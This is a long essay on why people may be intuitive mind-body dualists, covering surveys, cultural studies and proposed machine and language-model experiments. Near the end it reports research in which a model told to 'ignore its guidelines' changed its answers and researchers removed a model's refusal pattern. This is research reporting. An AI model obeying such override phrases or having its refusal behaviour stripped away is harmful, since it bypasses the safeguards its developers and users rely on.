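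Díaz thinks that people who doubt the reduction of pain to brain activity are mostly doubting the science. In a fourth study, with 119 people, those who thought the research was good and complete were less likely to see a problem about consciousness. But the influence could also run the other way, since someone who feels that brain activity can't explain pain will naturally consider a study of brain activity incomplete. Díaz tried to rule this out by measuring how much people attend to their own experience, and found that it was unrelated to whether they saw a problem. This result also counts slightly against the self-model account, on which introspection causes the puzzlement. However, the questions covered things like feeling close to someone in silence and using one's feelings to solve personal problems, which a person can do often without ever attending to what a toothache is like.

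All four studies also measure considered opinions, which can differ from intuitions. The results are therefore good evidence that most of these people don't *believe* there is a hard problem, but weaker evidence about their intuitions. A version of Berent and Sansiveri's sorting task that paired "pain" with "brain" or "not brain" would help test the intuitions themselves.

Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, doubt that most people have the concept needed to see a hard problem of consciousness. In a study by Sytsma and Machery, laypeople were much more willing to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain, while philosophers mostly denied that it could do either. Sytsma and Ozdemir extended this study to other cultures. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, argues that if phenomenal consciousness were obvious without training in philosophy,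 laypeople would group these two states together as philosophers do.

As noted earlier, laypeople may have understood the robot's seeing red as merely detecting it. But even if they lack a general concept of phenomenal states, they could still be puzzled by a particular one. A child can wonder why a burn hurts without having a word that covers burns, tickles and the colour red. In everyday language, people usually talk about such states one at a time. In a database of conversations with children and adolescents, Reuter found "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times, but "conscious" and related terms hardly ever.

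People may not think of pain as an experience. Reuter reports a study in which participants read about a wounded soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over. About 70% chose the answer that he has a pain during the battle but doesn't feel it, over the answer that he has no pain. If pain is something in a leg, it isn't odd to investigate it physically. The puzzle arises only for the *feeling* of pain, so survey questions need to specify the feeling. Díaz specified it in his question about identity, but in his question about explanation he asked about the "properties of pain".

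More general questions about explanation don't reveal a widespread belief in a gap either. Gottlieb and Lombrozo found that people were less confident that science could explain a phenomenon when it seemed accessible only to the person experiencing it. But Díaz notes that, according to Sytsma and Ozdemir, average agreement that science could fully explain an item was above the midpoint for the vast majority of items. People can think that love is harder to explain than memory and still expect science to explain both.

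### The case that dualism is learned

Barlev and Shtulman (2021) argue that dualism depends heavily on culture. Shtulman (2022), in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, restates the case and concludes that dualism isn't a byproduct of evolved cognition. Much of the evidence is about gods. Shtulman argues that if we naturally think of minds without bodies, children should start with a bodiless God and add a body only if their culture tells them to. They seem to do the opposite. Young children are as likely to say that God eats and grows as that God thinks and dreams, and they typically draw God as an ordinary man. Adolescents draw something more symbolic, such as a beam of light.

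A study in India by Shtulman and colleagues shows how culture affects the human properties people attribute to gods. Hindu and Muslim children of all ages attributed bodily abilities, such as eating and jumping, to the Hindu god Ganesha. Young Hindu children attributed nearly as many human properties to Allah, while older Muslim children attributed far fewer. Adults also differ. Given a list of bodily properties, Finnish adults attributed 22% of them to God, Americans 35% and Hindus in India 60%.

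Even adults who profess belief in a bodiless God may keep an older idea of God as having a body. In *The Embodied God*, Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019) describe intuitions about a person's physical nature as interfering with Christian beliefs. In a related experiment that Shtulman describes, believers judged statements about God as quickly as they could. They were slower and less accurate with "God can occupy the space inside a boulder" than with the same statement about a church, although both must be true if God is everywhere.

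This evidence is a serious problem for the claim that people think of minds as bodiless by default. It doesn't show that people aren't dualists, because a typical dualist thinks that a living person has both a mind and a body. If a child models God on the people she knows, she will give God a body whether or not she is a dualist. To find out if she is one, we would have to ask her whether God could leave that body or move to another.

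The findings about gods count more strongly against the idea that folk physics and mindreading can't combine their results. If they couldn't, thinking about what God knows should not make people think about where God can fit. Belief in reincarnation raises the same difficulty. A reincarnated person has moved to a new body, but Shtulman reports that people rely on birthmarks and scars to decide who has come back, and treat them as better evidence than personality.

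Ideas about the afterlife often involve bodies too. The dead in the *Odyssey* and the *Epic of Gilgamesh* do ordinary physical things. Hodge (2008) challenges the claim that humans are intuitively *Cartesian* dualists, who see themselves as immaterial minds that use physical bodies. Someone who imagines her grandmother walking in a garden in heaven believes her grandmother has outlived one body, but doesn't believe she is now without a body.

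Shtulman's other main evidence is that children say that all human properties end at death and must learn otherwise from their culture. The answers of the seven-year-olds in Madagascar fit this claim better than those of Bering and Bjorklund's youngest participants, who often said that both kinds of state continued. Neither group's answers support the idea that children start out expecting only the mind to survive. However, children may already think of minds as separable in other circumstances, as many of those who watched Penny seemed to, and learn only later that *death* doesn't end a person.

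Defenders can reply that dualism is a bias that other beliefs sometimes outweigh. In *How to tell a dualist?*, Berent compares it to a taste for good coffee. John and Bill both want tasty, cheap coffee, but John goes to an expensive café because he cares more about taste, while Bill goes elsewhere because he cares more about price. Bill's choice doesn't show that he is indifferent to taste. Similarly, someone who leaves food for the dead may still tend to separate mind from body, but have another belief that matters more on that occasion.

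Berent's own example of such a belief is essentialism. People judged that knowledge that might be innate, such as the difference between living and non-living things, was more likely to survive death than knowledge that a person obviously learns, such as the difference between Paris and London. Dualism alone wouldn't predict this, since both kinds of knowledge are equally mental. Berent suggests that people think innate knowledge is more likely to survive because it seems closer to the person's essence.

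This reply could excuse any result, because it treats dualist answers as evidence of the bias and materialist answers as evidence that something outweighed it. To avoid this, defenders need to say in advance where the bias will still be noticeable. If the bias exists, people who mostly think that death ends everything should still make more exceptions for the mind than for the body. The 24-country study found this even among the least religious participants, who made an estimated 17.2% more continuity judgements about mental states than about bodily ones. This is the best evidence for the weaker version of intuitive dualism, but the difference could also come from people's greater uncertainty about what love depends on. The low rate of dualist answers among people who reject an afterlife suggests that any such bias is modest.

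### Why universality cannot choose between the accounts

If future studies show that everyone shares the intuition, supporters of both Bloom's account and the self-model account could cite this as support. People everywhere have the folk physics and mindreading that Bloom's account relies on, but presumably they also have a model of their own states. Chudek and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations could predict early and widespread dualism, and they mention separate systems for objects and agents only as an example.

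A calculation makes the point more exact. Evidence favours one account over another to the extent that the first makes it more likely:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | two-systems) / P(evidence | self-model)

The numbers here are only illustrative. If both accounts make a shared intuition 90% likely, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so someone who thought the accounts equally plausible before learning that everyone shares the intuition should still think so afterwards. Now suppose researchers look for a more specific pattern that is 70% likely on the two-systems account and 20% likely on the self-model account. If they find it, the ratio is 3.5, and even odds become 3.5 to 1 in favour of two systems, a probability of about 78%. If they don't find it, the probabilities to compare are 30% and 80%, and even odds become about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the self-model.

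Universality can still count against the idea that people learn dualism from particular traditions. If a shared intuition is 30% likely on that idea and 90% likely on each of the other two accounts, finding one favours each of them over learning by 3 to 1. Finding that people don't share the intuition favours learning over each of the others by 7 to 1, because the probabilities are then 70% and 10%. Shtulman's criticisms of Bloom's account are therefore as much a problem for a self-model account of dualism.

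Knowing which intuitions are universal may still help decide between the two accounts, because Bloom's explains the separable self better than the explanatory gap, while the self-model account explains the gap better. If people in every society found it natural for a self to change bodies, but only those who had studied philosophy were puzzled to learn that a burn hurts because of brain activity, that would favour Bloom's account. If people everywhere were puzzled by this, including people who thought that death ended everything, that would favour the self-model account. Researchers can't yet make this comparison, because the cross-cultural studies of death and body switching didn't ask about the explanatory gap, and Díaz recruited all his participants through a single online platform.

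Irvine, in a commentary on Chalmers, argues that we should take seriously the possibility that some people have no problem intuitions about consciousness, and that current explanations don't fit this well. If everyone has the same self-model, supporters of that explanation need to explain why a quarter of Díaz's third group wrote that pain is more than brain activity and others didn't. They could say that the model gives everyone the same impression but people differ in whether they trust that impression. This would be plausible if sceptics still showed signs of the impression on quick or indirect tests.

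### Patterns that would favour one account

Societies differ in how freely people speculate about one another's thoughts and in how much they encourage people to attend to their own feelings. Suppose dualism was stronger where people speculated more about others, whatever their religion, but was unrelated to how much they attended to their own feelings. One might give this pattern a probability of 70% if the two-systems account is true and 20% if the self-model account is true. The opposite pattern would favour the self-model account. But if Carruthers is right that people mostly use mindreading to understand themselves, the two probabilities would be closer together. If they were 70% and 60%, for example, the first pattern would favour two systems by less than 1.2 to 1.

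The age at which children develop the intuitions could also help decide between the two accounts. On the two-systems account, children should separate mind from body as readily for other people as for themselves. On the self-model account, the impression starts with their own states, so they should find their own toothache puzzling before they find anyone else's so. A study could ask children of different ages whether a doctor who knew everything about their tooth and brain would know what the ache was like, then ask the same about a friend's ache. If children in several societies consistently answered the two questions differently, that would be much stronger evidence for the self-model account than another demonstration that children can follow a story about changing bodies.

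Researchers could also compare how people in many societies think about sensations and about ordinary beliefs. If people everywhere thought that a complete description of the brain would leave out only sensations, that would be hard to explain by a single mindreading system or by religious teaching, which usually concerns what happens to the whole person.

Some striking results don't help decide between the two explanations. In Vancouver, moving the eyes to the triangle multiplied the odds of seeing a switch by about eight. Both the explanation based on mindreading and the self-model account predict this effect, because everyone needs mindreading to work out which shape is Penny.

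## What each account predicts for machines built to test it

Everyone who answers a questionnaire about minds has folk physics, mindreading and some way of tracking their own mental states. Psychologists can't remove one of these to see whether dualism disappears too, but engineers could build a machine that has one and lacks another. Chalmers suggests testing explanations of the problem intuitions by building the proposed mechanism into a program and checking whether its reports resemble ours.

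### Four designs

The accounts could be tested in a simulated world where blocks slide and collide, and small robots push them around to get at things they need. A machine receives pictures of this world and learns to predict what happens next. Each version of the machine has either two predictors, one for objects and one for agents, or a single predictor for everything. Each version also either has or lacks a self-monitor, which stores short labels for some of the machine's internal states, like the label RED in the robot that looked at a tomato.

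The table lists predictions derived from the two accounts, not experimental results. A machine counts as "dualist" if it classes an agent's mind and body, or a mental state and the physical process behind it, as two things. The predictions for the two-systems account assume Bloom's version of it. Those for the self-model account assume that the model gives sensations simple labels but represents beliefs as relations to a content.

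| Design | Account | Other agents' minds | The machine's own states | Beliefs and sensations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictors, no self-monitor | Two-systems | Dualist | Dualist if it applies the agent predictor to itself | No difference |
| Separate predictors, no self-monitor | Self-model | Not dualist | Not dualist | No difference |
| One predictor, self-monitor | Two-systems | Not dualist | Not dualist | No difference |
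| One predictor, self-monitor | Self-model | Dualist only if it uses its own labels for others | Dualist | More dualist about sensations |
| Separate predictors, self-monitor | Two-systems | Dualist | Dualist if it applies the agent predictor to itself | No difference |
| Separate predictors, self-monitor | Self-model | Dualist only if it uses its own labels for others | Dualist | More dualist about sensations |
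| One predictor, no self-monitor | Either | Not dualist | Not dualist | No difference |

The machines with only one of the two features provide the clearest test, because the accounts make opposite predictions about them. The machine with both features is the most like a person, and either account can explain why it would be a dualist, but the accounts disagree about whether it will treat beliefs differently from sensations. The machine with neither feature is a control: if it gives dualist answers, they must come from the questions or from some other part of the machine.

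Testing Jack's version of the two-systems account requires another machine design, with one predictor for agents' beliefs and desires and a second for their feelings. Jack's version, unlike Bloom's, predicts that this machine will resist classifying feelings as physical more than it resists classifying beliefs as physical.

Dualism might also require both features. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine with both gives dualist answers 70% of the time and the other three do so 10% of the time. Neither feature then has any effect without the other. But machines with separate predictors average 40% dualist answers and machines with a single predictor average 10%. The averages for machines with and without a self-monitor are also 40% and 10%. Someone who looked only at these averages would think each account was partly right.

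In 1987, Chalmers argued that nearly every intelligent machine would claim to be conscious and find its own consciousness puzzling. If he was right, the four designs may differ only while the machines are fairly limited. He also expects any intelligent system to represent its own states, so a very capable machine might develop a self-monitor that nobody designed. Chalmers later held that self-models don't inevitably produce puzzlement, which is compatible with his 1987 claim as long as an intelligent machine would also have something like sensations to represent. Molyneux argued in 2012 that a robot would inevitably have problem intuitions, because its attempts to identify subjective states with objective ones would lead to a regress. Chalmers is sceptical of this argument.

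### From predictions to judgements

A machine with separate predictors for objects and agents doesn't necessarily represent body and mind as two things. Its object predictor might give a 95% probability that a robot's arm will stay where it is, while its agent predictor gives a 90% probability that the arm will reach for a block. To predict what the arm will do, the machine only has to learn which predictor is more reliable in which circumstances. It could do this perfectly without representing how many things are in front of it.

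The machine therefore also needs a reasoner, a component that answers questions, and the reasoner needs a rule for deciding when two descriptions apply to the same thing. If the designers give it the rule that descriptions belong to different things when they don't translate into each other, every machine with separate predictors will be a dualist. If the rule is instead that descriptions belong to one thing when they apply to the same place at the same time, the machine will count a robot's mind and body as one thing. Either way, the experiment would only show what the designers had assumed.

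A self-monitor raises a similar problem, because the label RED doesn't include a weight. If programmers use the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement missing from a database as false, the reasoner will answer that the state RED has no weight. If they treat missing statements as unknown, it will answer "unknown."

A better approach is to give all four machines the same kind of reasoner and let it learn its rules from examples unrelated to minds. It could learn to count things from cases where a camera and a microphone pick up the same bell and others where the sight and the sound have different sources. It could learn about missing information from complete and incomplete lists. The two-systems account then predicts that a reasoner that correctly counts one bell will still count a robot as two things. The self-model account predicts that the reasoner will treat the monitor's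 labels as complete.

Experimenters could also test why the reasoner treats the labels as complete. One suggestion was that attending to a sensation for longer reveals little more about it. To test this, experimenters could build one monitor that returns the same label each time the reasoner consults it and another that adds detail each time. If only the unchanging labels led to dualist answers, that would support the suggestion.

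### Conditions for a fair test

The test machines must not learn their answers from people. Human writing often mentions souls and ghosts, so a machine trained on it could repeat dualist claims whatever its design. They would need a small artificial vocabulary, with words for shapes, colours, places and relations such as "same as" and "part of".

A machine could learn dualism from a simulated world even if that world contained no words. In many video games, for example, a character who dies reappears in a new body. A machine that had seen this happen would have good evidence that agents can change bodies, so each robot in the simulated world should keep one body and stop acting permanently when that body breaks.

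The questions must not suggest an answer either. "Is your mind separate from your body?" mentions two things. Experimenters could instead teach the machine to judge whether two descriptions of ordinary things refer to one thing or two, using equally many examples of the answers "one", "two" and "can't tell". They could then give it a description of what a robot is trying to do and a description of the robot's circuits. To test separability, they could ask what would remain if something were taken away. They would first train the machine on examples such as a box and its lid, where the box remains without the lid, and a box and its shape, where the shape doesn't remain without the box.

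For a program, however, some answers that sound dualist are true. The same software can run on another computer, so a machine that says it could leave its present hardware may be right without being committed to anything non-physical. Questions about its own states should therefore focus on identity. For example, the experimenters could show it that RED always occurs when a certain circuit is active, show it how the circuit works, and ask whether RED and the circuit's activity are one thing or two.

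The self-monitor should cover both beliefs and sensations but leave out the mechanisms that produce them. If it covered only sensations, the machine would have nothing to report about its beliefs, and we would learn little from a difference between its reports about beliefs and sensations.

The experimenters also need to decide in advance what counts as a dualist answer. "Can't tell" shouldn't count, because failing to determine whether two descriptions match is different from judging that they don't. "Two" should count only if the machine gives this answer more often for mental states than for comparable physical cases, such as readings from two unfamiliar sensors that respond to the same lamp. A machine that wrongly answers "two" for 55% of the lamp cases and gives the same answer for 60% of the mental ones is mostly just bad at matching descriptions. If the figures were 30% and 80%, it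 would be treating mental states as special. The experimenters might require a gap of at least 20 percentage points in most of 20 separately trained machines, since networks of the same design can learn to answer differently.

### A program that can't describe its colours

None of the researchers discussed below report testing their systems for dualist judgements. Luke Muehlhauser and the programmer Buck Shlegeris came closest, with a small program meant to reproduce other problem intuitions using mechanisms proposed by Chalmers, Kammerer and others. Muehlhauser described it in a 2017 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

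The program receives colours as numbers from 0 to 255 and stores them in memory. To answer questions, it uses a theorem prover, software that works out what follows from a set of statements. The theorem prover can access only the sizes of the differences between these numbers. The program can therefore answer whether the first colour it received was more like the second or the third. If someone asks whether the fourth colour was number 20, it answers that it doesn't know, even though that colour's number is in its memory.

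This also leads it to judge that colour inversion is possible. Suppose it has received colours 20, 25 and 90, which differ by 5, 65 and 70. Another program with the reversed colours 235, 230 and 165 would have the same differences. Muehlhauser and Shlegeris give the theorem prover the information that other agents also talk about colours, agree about which are similar and can't state their absolute values. From this, it can't rule out that another agent's colours are reversed.

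The program's third judgement is that an agent can't be wrong about its own experiences. The designers gave the program Kammerer's idea about illusions, according to which an illusory pain would have to hurt, so this output shows that the judgement follows from his idea, but not that a machine would arrive at the idea without help. The judgement about inversion is more informative because it depends on what information the reasoner lacks.

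The three judgements don't include the claim that colours are non-physical or could exist without the machine. The program resembles the design with one predictor and a self-monitor, since it has a single reasoner and a simplified record of its own states, but it doesn't predict anything and has no physical concepts to compare with its colours. Shlegeris also explains that the logic he used couldn't directly express the step from missing information to a dualist judgement, which Armstrong illustrated with the headless woman. The logic also couldn't represent a belief that someone holds by default but gives up after hearing an argument, so it is poorly suited to modelling an intuition that a person can overrule.

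Muehlhauser had guessed that programming a proposed mechanism would clarify something interesting about it in perhaps 20% of cases. He lowered that estimate after the project. He also concluded that a compelling explanation of a program with even ten mechanisms would be so long that hardly anyone would read it.

Several people have proposed that if a machine seems puzzled about consciousness, we have some reason to think it is conscious. Chalmers takes the program as a warning about this, because it reproduces parts of our reports but is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious. The four designs are meant to explain dualist answers, not to detect consciousness, so a machine's simplicity isn't an objection to them. But a single line of code can print "my mind is not physical", so the evidence would have to come from how the machine's answers varied with its design and with the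 kind of state in question.

### Networks that model their own attention

Engineers have done more with Graziano's version of the self-model account. According to *The attention schema theory*, the brain's model of attention depicts "a mysterious, physically impossible property", which people report as awareness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that a machine with such a model, if asked what it was, might report feeling that it had a mind focusing on the questioner's words. The networks in the experiments below couldn't give such an answer, because they output only movements, categories or coloured pixels.

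*The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) describes networks trained to follow a falling ball through visual noise and catch it with a paddle. The noise disappeared only inside a small window, which represented attention, and each network had to keep this window on the ball. Some networks had an attention schema, a separate map that always showed where the window was. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) describes the schema as essential for learning to control attention in that experiment.

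Piefke and colleagues then tested whether a network could develop a schema on its own. They replaced the map with a square that the network could move independently of the window. The trained network averaged 3.74 out of 4 points for keeping track of the ball. When the researchers made the square move at random, the average fell to 0.93. A second network could work out the window's exact location from the square alone 61% of the time, compared with 40% when the square moved at random. The trained network's square was only a rough guide to the window, but networks with an exact, built-in copy did no better at the task.

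This matters for the four designs because a machine that is supposed to lack a self-monitor might develop one. Experimenters would need to check for this, perhaps by training a second network to read the machine's internal states, as Piefke and colleagues did. However, their original network developed its schema from a square the researchers had given it, which was the same size as the window and started each trial in the same place.

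The experiment also supports the idea that a self-model can be useful while leaving things out. But the square leaves out precision and still represents a position and a size. If the network could describe its schema, it would presumably describe something in a particular place. People don't usually describe an immaterial mind that way. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) makes the related point about Graziano's theory that a model's usefulness for controlling attention doesn't yet explain the claims people make about awareness.

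### Does modelling oneself help with modelling others?

Graziano thinks people use the same schema for themselves and for others. If that holds for machines too, adding a self-monitor will also change how a machine predicts other agents, so the two features in the table won't be fully independent.

*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of combining attention with a component that might control it. Groups of agents had to cooperate on tasks such as avoiding randomly moving "ghosts" or cleaning a maze. Agents did best when they had a schema that learned to predict the output of their own attention and could switch parts of that attention off. But Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal, and better cooperation doesn't show that an agent represents anyone's mind.

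Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify pictures, recorded how each network distributed its attention, and scrambled half of the records. They then trained other networks to judge whether a record was real or scrambled, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the records came from networks with an attention schema, judges with a schema were right 80.9% of the time, and judges without one 70.6%. When the records came from networks without a schema, the figures were 54.6% and 52.8%.

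Having a schema therefore helped a judge mainly with networks that had one too, and whether the judged network had a schema mattered more than whether the judge did. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a schema makes a network's attention easier to interpret. Another possible explanation is that the schema networks' design sets some attention scores to zero, which may leave a pattern that looks more obviously wrong after scrambling. The schema networks were no better at classifying pictures, so the advantage didn't come from greater general ability.

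The difference of about ten points between the two kinds of judge is a practical problem for the test of dualism. A machine with a self-monitor might give more dualist answers about other agents than a machine without one, either because the monitor represents the machine's own states or because it makes the machine better at predicting agents. To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to compare machines that predict other agents equally well.

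Farrell and colleagues also describe work by Premakumar and colleagues in which networks that learned to predict the activity of their own inner layers became simpler, probably because simple activity is easier to predict. This could undermine a test of the self-model account, which relies on a simple model of a complicated process. If training also simplifies the process, the model may leave out much less than the designers intended, so they would need to measure how much it leaves out.

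Engineers have since built attention schemas for more practical purposes. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) adds one to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to manage their attention. Better attention management wouldn't show whether the schema makes a system's states seem non-physical to it.

### Networks that predict agents and objects

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a network that predicts what other agents will do. One part summarises an agent's past behaviour as its "character", a second summarises its current mental state, and a third uses both summaries to predict its next moves. ToMnet learned that agents with a limited view of their surroundings can act on false beliefs. It also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which someone looks for an object where she left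 it because she doesn't know it has moved.

Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that people understand one another with almost no reference to the physical processes inside them. We can predict what a friend will order for lunch without estimating the activity of her neurons. ToMnet's summaries of agents also leave out their internal machinery, as the two-systems account says mindreading does. But such a summary needn't represent a mind. In the first experiment, ToMnet formed a "character" for each agent, even though the agents had no goals or beliefs and chose each move at random with fixed probabilities, such as a high chance of going left.

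*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes several successors to ToMnet, including ToMnet+, which works out agents' social connections from their movements and predicts, with over 80% accuracy, where they want to go. The review also credits the original ToMnet with understanding its own mental state. But the network Rabinowitz and colleagues describe receives information only about the agents it observes and their surroundings, so it has no self-monitor.

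To turn ToMnet into the design with separate predictors, engineers would have to add a network that predicts how objects behave. They could train it on films of blocks that slide, fall and collide, then show it a block passing through a wall. If its prediction error rose sharply, they could interpret the rise in much the same way that psychologists interpret a baby's longer looking. The object predictor would also have to cover the agents' bodies, because a machine might arrive at Bloom's kind of dualism through conflicts between the two predictors. For example, one might predict that an arm will stay still while the other predicts that it will reach for something. This conflict couldn't arise in ToMnet, whose agents are points on a grid and have no arms.

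## What language models' statements about minds can show

Unlike the small networks built to track balls or predict agents, a large language model can answer questions about minds and bodies. It learned to do this by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. If people are intuitive dualists, their writing will mention ghosts, souls and body swaps and use phrases like "my brain", and a model that predicts this writing well will sometimes produce dualist statements too. Because this would happen whether people's dualism comes from separate systems for folk physics and mindreading or from a self-model, the statements alone support neither account. They could still help show whether people might *learn* dualism.

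### Davinci the Dualist

In *Davinci the Dualist*, Berent and Sansiveri (2024) compared two OpenAI models, davinci (GPT-3) and its descendant text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5). Neither model has innate core knowledge, so Berent and Sansiveri reasoned that if the models showed the human pattern, it must be learnable without such knowledge.

They used traits from Berent's research on people: 40 epistemic ones, such as distinguishing right from wrong, and 40 actions or emotions, such as squatting or feeling angry. In the fullest wording, the model read that John has the trait and is in a brain scanner while having "this thought". It then had to answer yes or no to whether the thought would show up in the scan. Berent and Sansiveri recorded the probability the model gave to "yes" as a share of its total for "yes" and "no", so 0.5 means no preference. They tried five wordings:

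| Wording of the question | GPT-3: epistemic | GPT-3: other | GPT-3.5: epistemic | GPT-3.5: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the trait and labels it (e.g. "thought") | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| "This thought", without naming the trait | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| "A thought", without naming the trait | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Names the trait twice, no label | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
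| Names the trait, then says "this", no label | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Twenty people who answered the last version averaged 0.34 for epistemic traits and 0.58 for the other traits. GPT-3 showed a much smaller difference in the same direction. GPT-3.5 showed a far larger difference than people, but only with some wordings.

Most of GPT-3.5's difference between epistemic and other traits came from the word "thought". A question about "a thought" that doesn't name the trait is the same for all 40 epistemic traits, so the gap between 0.01 and 1.00 reflects how the model responded to a few category words, not to 80 traits. The fourth wording is better evidence because it names each trait without labeling it. With that wording, GPT-3.5 still gave lower probabilities for epistemic traits, and its answers correlated with people's at 0.47, but it leaned towards "yes" even for epistemic traits.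 As with human participants, a lower rating may also reflect beliefs about what scanners can detect.

Berent and Sansiveri then asked GPT-3.5 whether the traits would persist after John's death. People rate epistemic traits as more likely than others to persist, but GPT-3.5 answered "no" every time, even when told to assume an afterlife. Berent and Sansiveri suggest that it had acquired two conflicting biases, towards dualism and towards the view that life ends at death. They compare it to people who deny an afterlife but still make exceptions for the mind, though GPT-3.5 made no exceptions. It also answered "no" to everything in one version of the brain question, so it may have been responding to the form of the questions.

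Berent and Sansiveri also conclude that the bias grows as models get better at learning. But in a preprint of the study, they report that GPT-3 got only 52% of simple yes-or-no questions about sums right, while GPT-3.5 got them all right (Berent and Sansiveri, 2023). GPT-3's answers may therefore have been close to 0.5 because it was bad at yes-or-no questions, not because it was less of a dualist. OpenAI had also used people's ratings of answers to train GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), but not GPT-3 (davinci), to follow instructions, so the two models differed in more than their ability to learn from text.

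### What a model can learn from dualists

Berent and Sansiveri conclude that dualism is partly learnable without core knowledge, and that this raises the burden of proof for theories that trace it to core knowledge. They don't claim that people learn it the way the models did. Their result counts against the strong view that no learner could acquire dualism from experience without innate help.

A language model can learn from text that roses smell sweet and drains don't, without smelling anything, but the people who wrote the text needed a sense of smell. Similarly, a model might learn dualism from writers who could only have come to it through core knowledge or a self-model. Berent and Sansiveri accept the core-knowledge explanation, suggesting that human writing may contain the bias because people are natural dualists. Finding dualism in a model's statements therefore gives only limited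 support to Barlev and Shtulman's view that dualism depends heavily on culture.

### Newer models and trained answers

The two davinci models are now several generations old. Berent and Sansiveri didn't test GPT-4 because it didn't provide the probabilities their method needed. Repeating the study on a model from 2025 or 2026 would also raise a new problem because developers now train models on what to say about minds.

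Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the origins of language models' statements about minds in models with published training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a large collection of text for the first stage of training. It occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in the example conversations later used to turn another model, OLMo 2, into an assistant. When asked whether it was conscious, the finished assistant's answer was no in 23 of 25 attempts. When it was told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, its answer was yes in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day, with riverside walks and birdsong, in 24 of 25.

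Šekrst concludes that a model's trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading systems, but training models to deny consciousness is widespread. DeTure, in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), measured denials of consciousness across 115 models and attributes them to training.

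Safety training may also affect models' answers to questions that aren't about themselves. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, studied three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. Asked whether there is life after death, the models averaged −0.73 on a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), compared with +0.61 for people in the United States. When the researchers removed the pattern of internal activity that makes the models refuse harmful requests, the average rose to −0.07. A recent model's denial of an afterlife may therefore reflect safety training more than what the model learned about death from human writing.

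### Training without talk of minds

One remedy would be to remove the relevant text before training. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) describes how Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, passed on a question he attributed to the researcher Ilya Sutskever about whether something like consciousness would still emerge in a model whose training data never mentioned it. Susan Schneider and Ed Turner had proposed a related test of whether an AI system can describe features of consciousness without having been trained on them. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers says he thinks a model that did so would provide at least somewhat stronger evidence of consciousness than one that imitates human claims.

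A test of dualism has to find out whether a language model separates minds from bodies without being taught to, but it needn't settle whether the model is conscious. *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training a large enough model would cost $3 million to $30 million. A commenter working on a smaller project had trained models of about 3 billion parameters and planned others of about 8 billion. He promised results but gave none in the comment. Because properly filtered training data wouldn't contain the word "consciousness", he planned to test for particular intuitions, such as whether colours could be inverted and whether it makes sense to talk about minds independently of bodies. These are close to the problem intuitions that both accounts are meant to explain.

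Filtering training data can limit what a model learns about a well-defined topic. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* reports that filtering kept hazardous knowledge out of 6.9-billion-parameter models without harming their general performance. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with medical content filtered out would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

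Talk about minds is harder to remove from training data than talk about medicine, because a novel can describe wanting, remembering and deceiving on every page without mentioning consciousness. A model trained without such passages may not understand questions about minds, but a model trained on them could use them to reconstruct the idea of consciousness. The LessWrong proposal includes training a second model without some other concept, and a commenter suggests love. If the second model reconstructed love as easily as the first reconstructed consciousness, the result would show how well models fill gaps, and little about consciousness in particular.

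Removing text about consciousness from a language model's training data wouldn't be enough to test whether the model would arrive at dualism on its own. A model that had never read about qualia could still learn about a separable self from *Freaky Friday*, in which a mother and daughter swap bodies, so researchers would also have to remove text about souls, ghosts and the afterlife. The remaining text would still reflect how people think. For example, people don't write that a belief weighs two kilos, and a model could learn from this omission that beliefs aren't the kind of thing that has a weight.

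If a well-filtered model still treated minds and bodies as two things, that would be evidence that dualism doesn't have to come from explicit teaching. It wouldn't favour either of the other accounts, since the model might have developed separate ways of reasoning about people and objects, a model of its own states, or both. If the model didn't treat minds and bodies as two things, that would show even less, since a particular model may fail to learn something because of its own limitations, as Berent and Sansiveri point out.

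### Changing a model's internal activity

To distinguish the accounts, researchers need to change one of the proposed causes and see whether dualist judgements also change. Kim and colleagues did something close to this. They recorded their models' internal activity on replies that affirmed being conscious and on replies that denied it. They took the difference between the two averages as a "consciousness vector" and added it to the models' activity while the models answered other questions.

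The models' average rating of whether they had a soul rose from 2.35 to 7.43 out of 10, and their average answer about life after death moved from −0.73 to +0.53. Their scores on mindreading tests didn't change significantly. This appears to support the self-model account, because the researchers changed how the models represented themselves, and the models' answers shifted toward belief in souls without a significant change in mindreading.

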